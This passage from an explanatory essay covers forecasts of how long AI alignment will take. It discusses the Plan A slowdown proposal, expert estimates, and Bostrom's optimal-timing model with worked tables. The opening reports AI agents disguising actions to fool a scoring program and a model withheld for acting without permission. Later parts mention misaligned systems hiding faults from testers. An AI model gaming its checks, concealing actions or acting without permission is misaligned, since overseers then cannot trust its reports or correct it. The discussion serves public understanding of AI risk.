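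Other findings may not hold for future models. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives largely because current models write out much of their reasoning in words, and a future model might not. Cotra found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their actions to fool the scoring program. She thinks they could easily have tried to fool people instead. She also thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but her main worry is reasonable. More capable agents might hide their actions better, so the next failure might give no clear warning.

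OpenAI's next models give a rough test of how much it learned. A month after publishing these changes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was still too ready to act without permission, so OpenAI's training had not yet prevented this kind of failure.

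## Forecasts and models of how long alignment will take

Nobody can calculate how long alignment will take, so the published estimates rely on expert judgement or on simple models with assumed numbers. They range from a year or two to several decades, partly because some are about how long the research would take and others are about how long people could or should wait for it.

### Plan A

"AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040 and verify that both comply. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

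Under the plan, AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and both countries then pause development there. They keep the systems in guarded data centres, have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, and put them to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved after that, the pause continues.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says he thinks a few months would not be enough for alignment, because a misaligned system may hide its faults, so developers can't rely on testing it and fixing what they find. They may also have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence, and some safety measures slow training. He expects the work to take more than a year, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if only people did the research. He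 thinks a few years is plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as people.

A billion such researchers would do 100 billion years of human thinking every year. By comparison, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study took 70 person-years. If a workforce that large still needs a few years, most of that time is presumably spent on work that more thinking can't speed up, such as training new systems and finding out whether to trust them.

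Kokotajlo uses history only in passing, asking when anyone has ever solved a problem like alignment in three months. Engineers have sometimes come fairly close. Merrison's committee wrote usable rules for box-girder bridges in seven months, and investigators at Farnborough explained the Comet crashes in less than a year. But both groups had wreckage to examine and understood most of the physics. The record therefore supports his doubts about three months but doesn't show whether a decade is enough.

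Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. For the risk to drop from 50 percent to 15 percent by 2040, it would have to fall by about 8 percent a year. Flying has become safer at a similar rate, 7.4 percent a year since 1968, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because Plan A changes much more than the time available. The authors also give only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like their plan will happen, and overall Kokotajlo thinks researchers won't solve alignment in time.

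### How long a slowdown could last

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a slowdown can't last indefinitely because agreements between rivals collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

A country could also cheat. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so a system that needs a data centre the size of a city today might eventually run on a university's computers, which inspectors could not track. Alexander adds that the longer people wait, the greater the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He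 concludes that a slowdown could last for decades but not centuries.

All of these reasons limit the time available but don't affect how much time alignment needs. If a treaty is likely to last 20 years and alignment needs 40, the treaty will probably collapse before researchers finish. Alexander more or less accepts the distinction. In the scenario, trustworthy AI systems take over safeguards such as control of nuclear weapons around 2040, which makes further delay much less dangerous. If those systems then needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he thinks people should give them that long. He says the scenario has superintelligence arrive soon after 2040 only to keep the story moving, so the date is not an estimate of how long alignment will take.

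### An extra year, or thirty

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for much less in September 2026, when he called for slowing development enough to gain an extra year or two. If the risk of a catastrophe fell as fast as the risk of flying did, two more years would reduce it from 25 percent, the top of the range Amodei has given, to about 21 percent. Halving it in two years would require it to fall by about 29 percent a year. His request makes most sense if AI-assisted research makes alignment progress several times faster than aviation safety did, and experiments have so far shown such a speedup only for failures that researchers can already score.

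Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks governments should slow AI down now. He expects superintelligence in two to three years but accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Like Hubinger, he worries that nobody has seen current alignment methods work on systems better than their supervisors. He adds that such systems will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors.

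Irving has seen a smaller example of good behaviour failing to carry over from one task to another. Around 2022, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

He wants pauses of at least a few months before especially dangerous training runs, and longer international ones if governments can agree to them. He thinks little would be lost at first, because people could spend even ten years learning to make better use of the models they already have. He doesn't estimate how long alignment will take, and his argument doesn't depend on an estimate. He argues that not knowing whether a method will work on a superhuman system is a reason to slow down, however far away the answer is.

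Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has used a toy model in which each direction of alignment research takes thirty years and adding people barely speeds it up. If each result depends on the one before, a hundred more researchers can explore more directions at once but can't finish any of them much sooner.

The thirty years are an assumption and don't come from the historical record. Cases of sustained work are a fairer comparison than the 34-year discovery lag for boilers, because hardly anyone was studying boilers for most of that time. Engineers took 19 years to find out whether emergency cooling water would reach a reactor's core, and about 25 years to turn pilots' opinions of an aircraft into quantities that designers could specify. These cases suggest that some problems need decades of work, though neither shows how much faster the work would have gone with more money or staff.

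Soares's model and Kokotajlo's estimate conflict less than they seem to. AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as humans can speed up work in which each result depends on the last, which 100 extra people cannot. They would get through thirty years of pure thinking in under four months, but they would save much less time if those years consisted mostly of experiments.

### What waiting costs

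In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should be willing to wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A safer operation may become available later, but the patient could die first.

In his model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If someone launches superintelligence and it goes well, medicine improves so much that they can expect another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. A choice between launching now and never launching would favour launching whenever

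(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

Waiting is usually better than launching immediately, because safety research reduces the risk by an assumed percentage each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year. After a wait of t years, the remaining life expectancy of someone alive today is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^t)

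The first part is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

| Wait | Share of people still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 50 percent | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88 percent | 30 percent | 875 years |
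| 9.4 years | 79 percent | 19 percent | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61 percent | 6 percent | 813 years |
| 40 years | 37 percent | 0.7 percent | 537 years |

The best length of time to wait is 9.4 years. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year and miss benefits they would otherwise have lived to receive.

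The best wait depends on the rate of progress. The next table shows this for a starting risk of 50 percent. The risks at launch and the row for aviation's rate are calculated from Bostrom's model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 7.4 percent (aviation) | 9.6 years | 24 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
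| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces it by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it is down to half a percent after two years, and more waiting would reduce it very little. Long waits make sense only between these extremes. The rate at which aviation's risk fell happens to be close to the one that gives the longest wait.

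Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about distant years, or in which life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. With a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait in these versions ranges from about 4 to 12.5 years.

These waits are all too short because the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, and at that rate the best wait in the example rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

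In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system directly. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 1.3 years, when it is still about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He invented these rates too, although some older fields did make rapid progress in bursts, as after the Comet crashes. But the Comet investigators were studying a failure that had already happened, while people studying a finished AI system would be trying to prevent one.

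Bostrom doesn't think his models justify any particular policy. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Whose lives count

The model counts only the lifespans of people alive today. Under this assumption, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of those people, and it doesn't matter that nobody would be born afterwards. Bostrom treats this as one part of a more complete moral view, and has considered future generations in earlier work.

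Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this leaves out most of what people care about. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. His reply addresses the wish for happy children better than the wish for the world not to end. Another reader argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality.

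One reader tested how much the results depend on this assumption by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years. So even a fairly small concern for future people removes most of the case for hurrying.

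Others doubted that everyone would get the new medicine, or thought doctors might extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom agrees with the second point. He also leaves out outcomes worse than death, which would be a reason for more caution.

### Using the historical record in the model

The history of other technologies can supply rates of progress for Bostrom's model, although he doesn't take his own rates from it. Deaths per mile on American western steamboats fell by about 7 percent a year from the late 1820s to the late 1850s. The rate of reported accidents at American chemical sites fell by about 6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. With a starting risk of 50 percent, either rate gives a wait of a little over nine years in the model, similar to the result for aviation.

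These rates are probably too optimistic for a field that doesn't yet understand its main hazard. They also come from operating experience, which nobody has with superintelligence. A field can go a long time without progress. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain, for example, rose by almost half between the 1850s and the 1860s. In the model, a starting risk of 50 percent and no progress would mean launching at once. That would be a strange response if progress was absent for lack of research, because a government could fund the research instead.

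A steady yearly decline in risk also does not describe a discovery lag well, because the risk may hardly change during the lag. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent until researchers make a discovery that cuts it to 5 percent. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, people who care only about their own life expectancy should be willing to wait up to about 27 years for that discovery, if they are sure it will come by then. The discovery lag was shorter than this for the Comet but longer for boilers.
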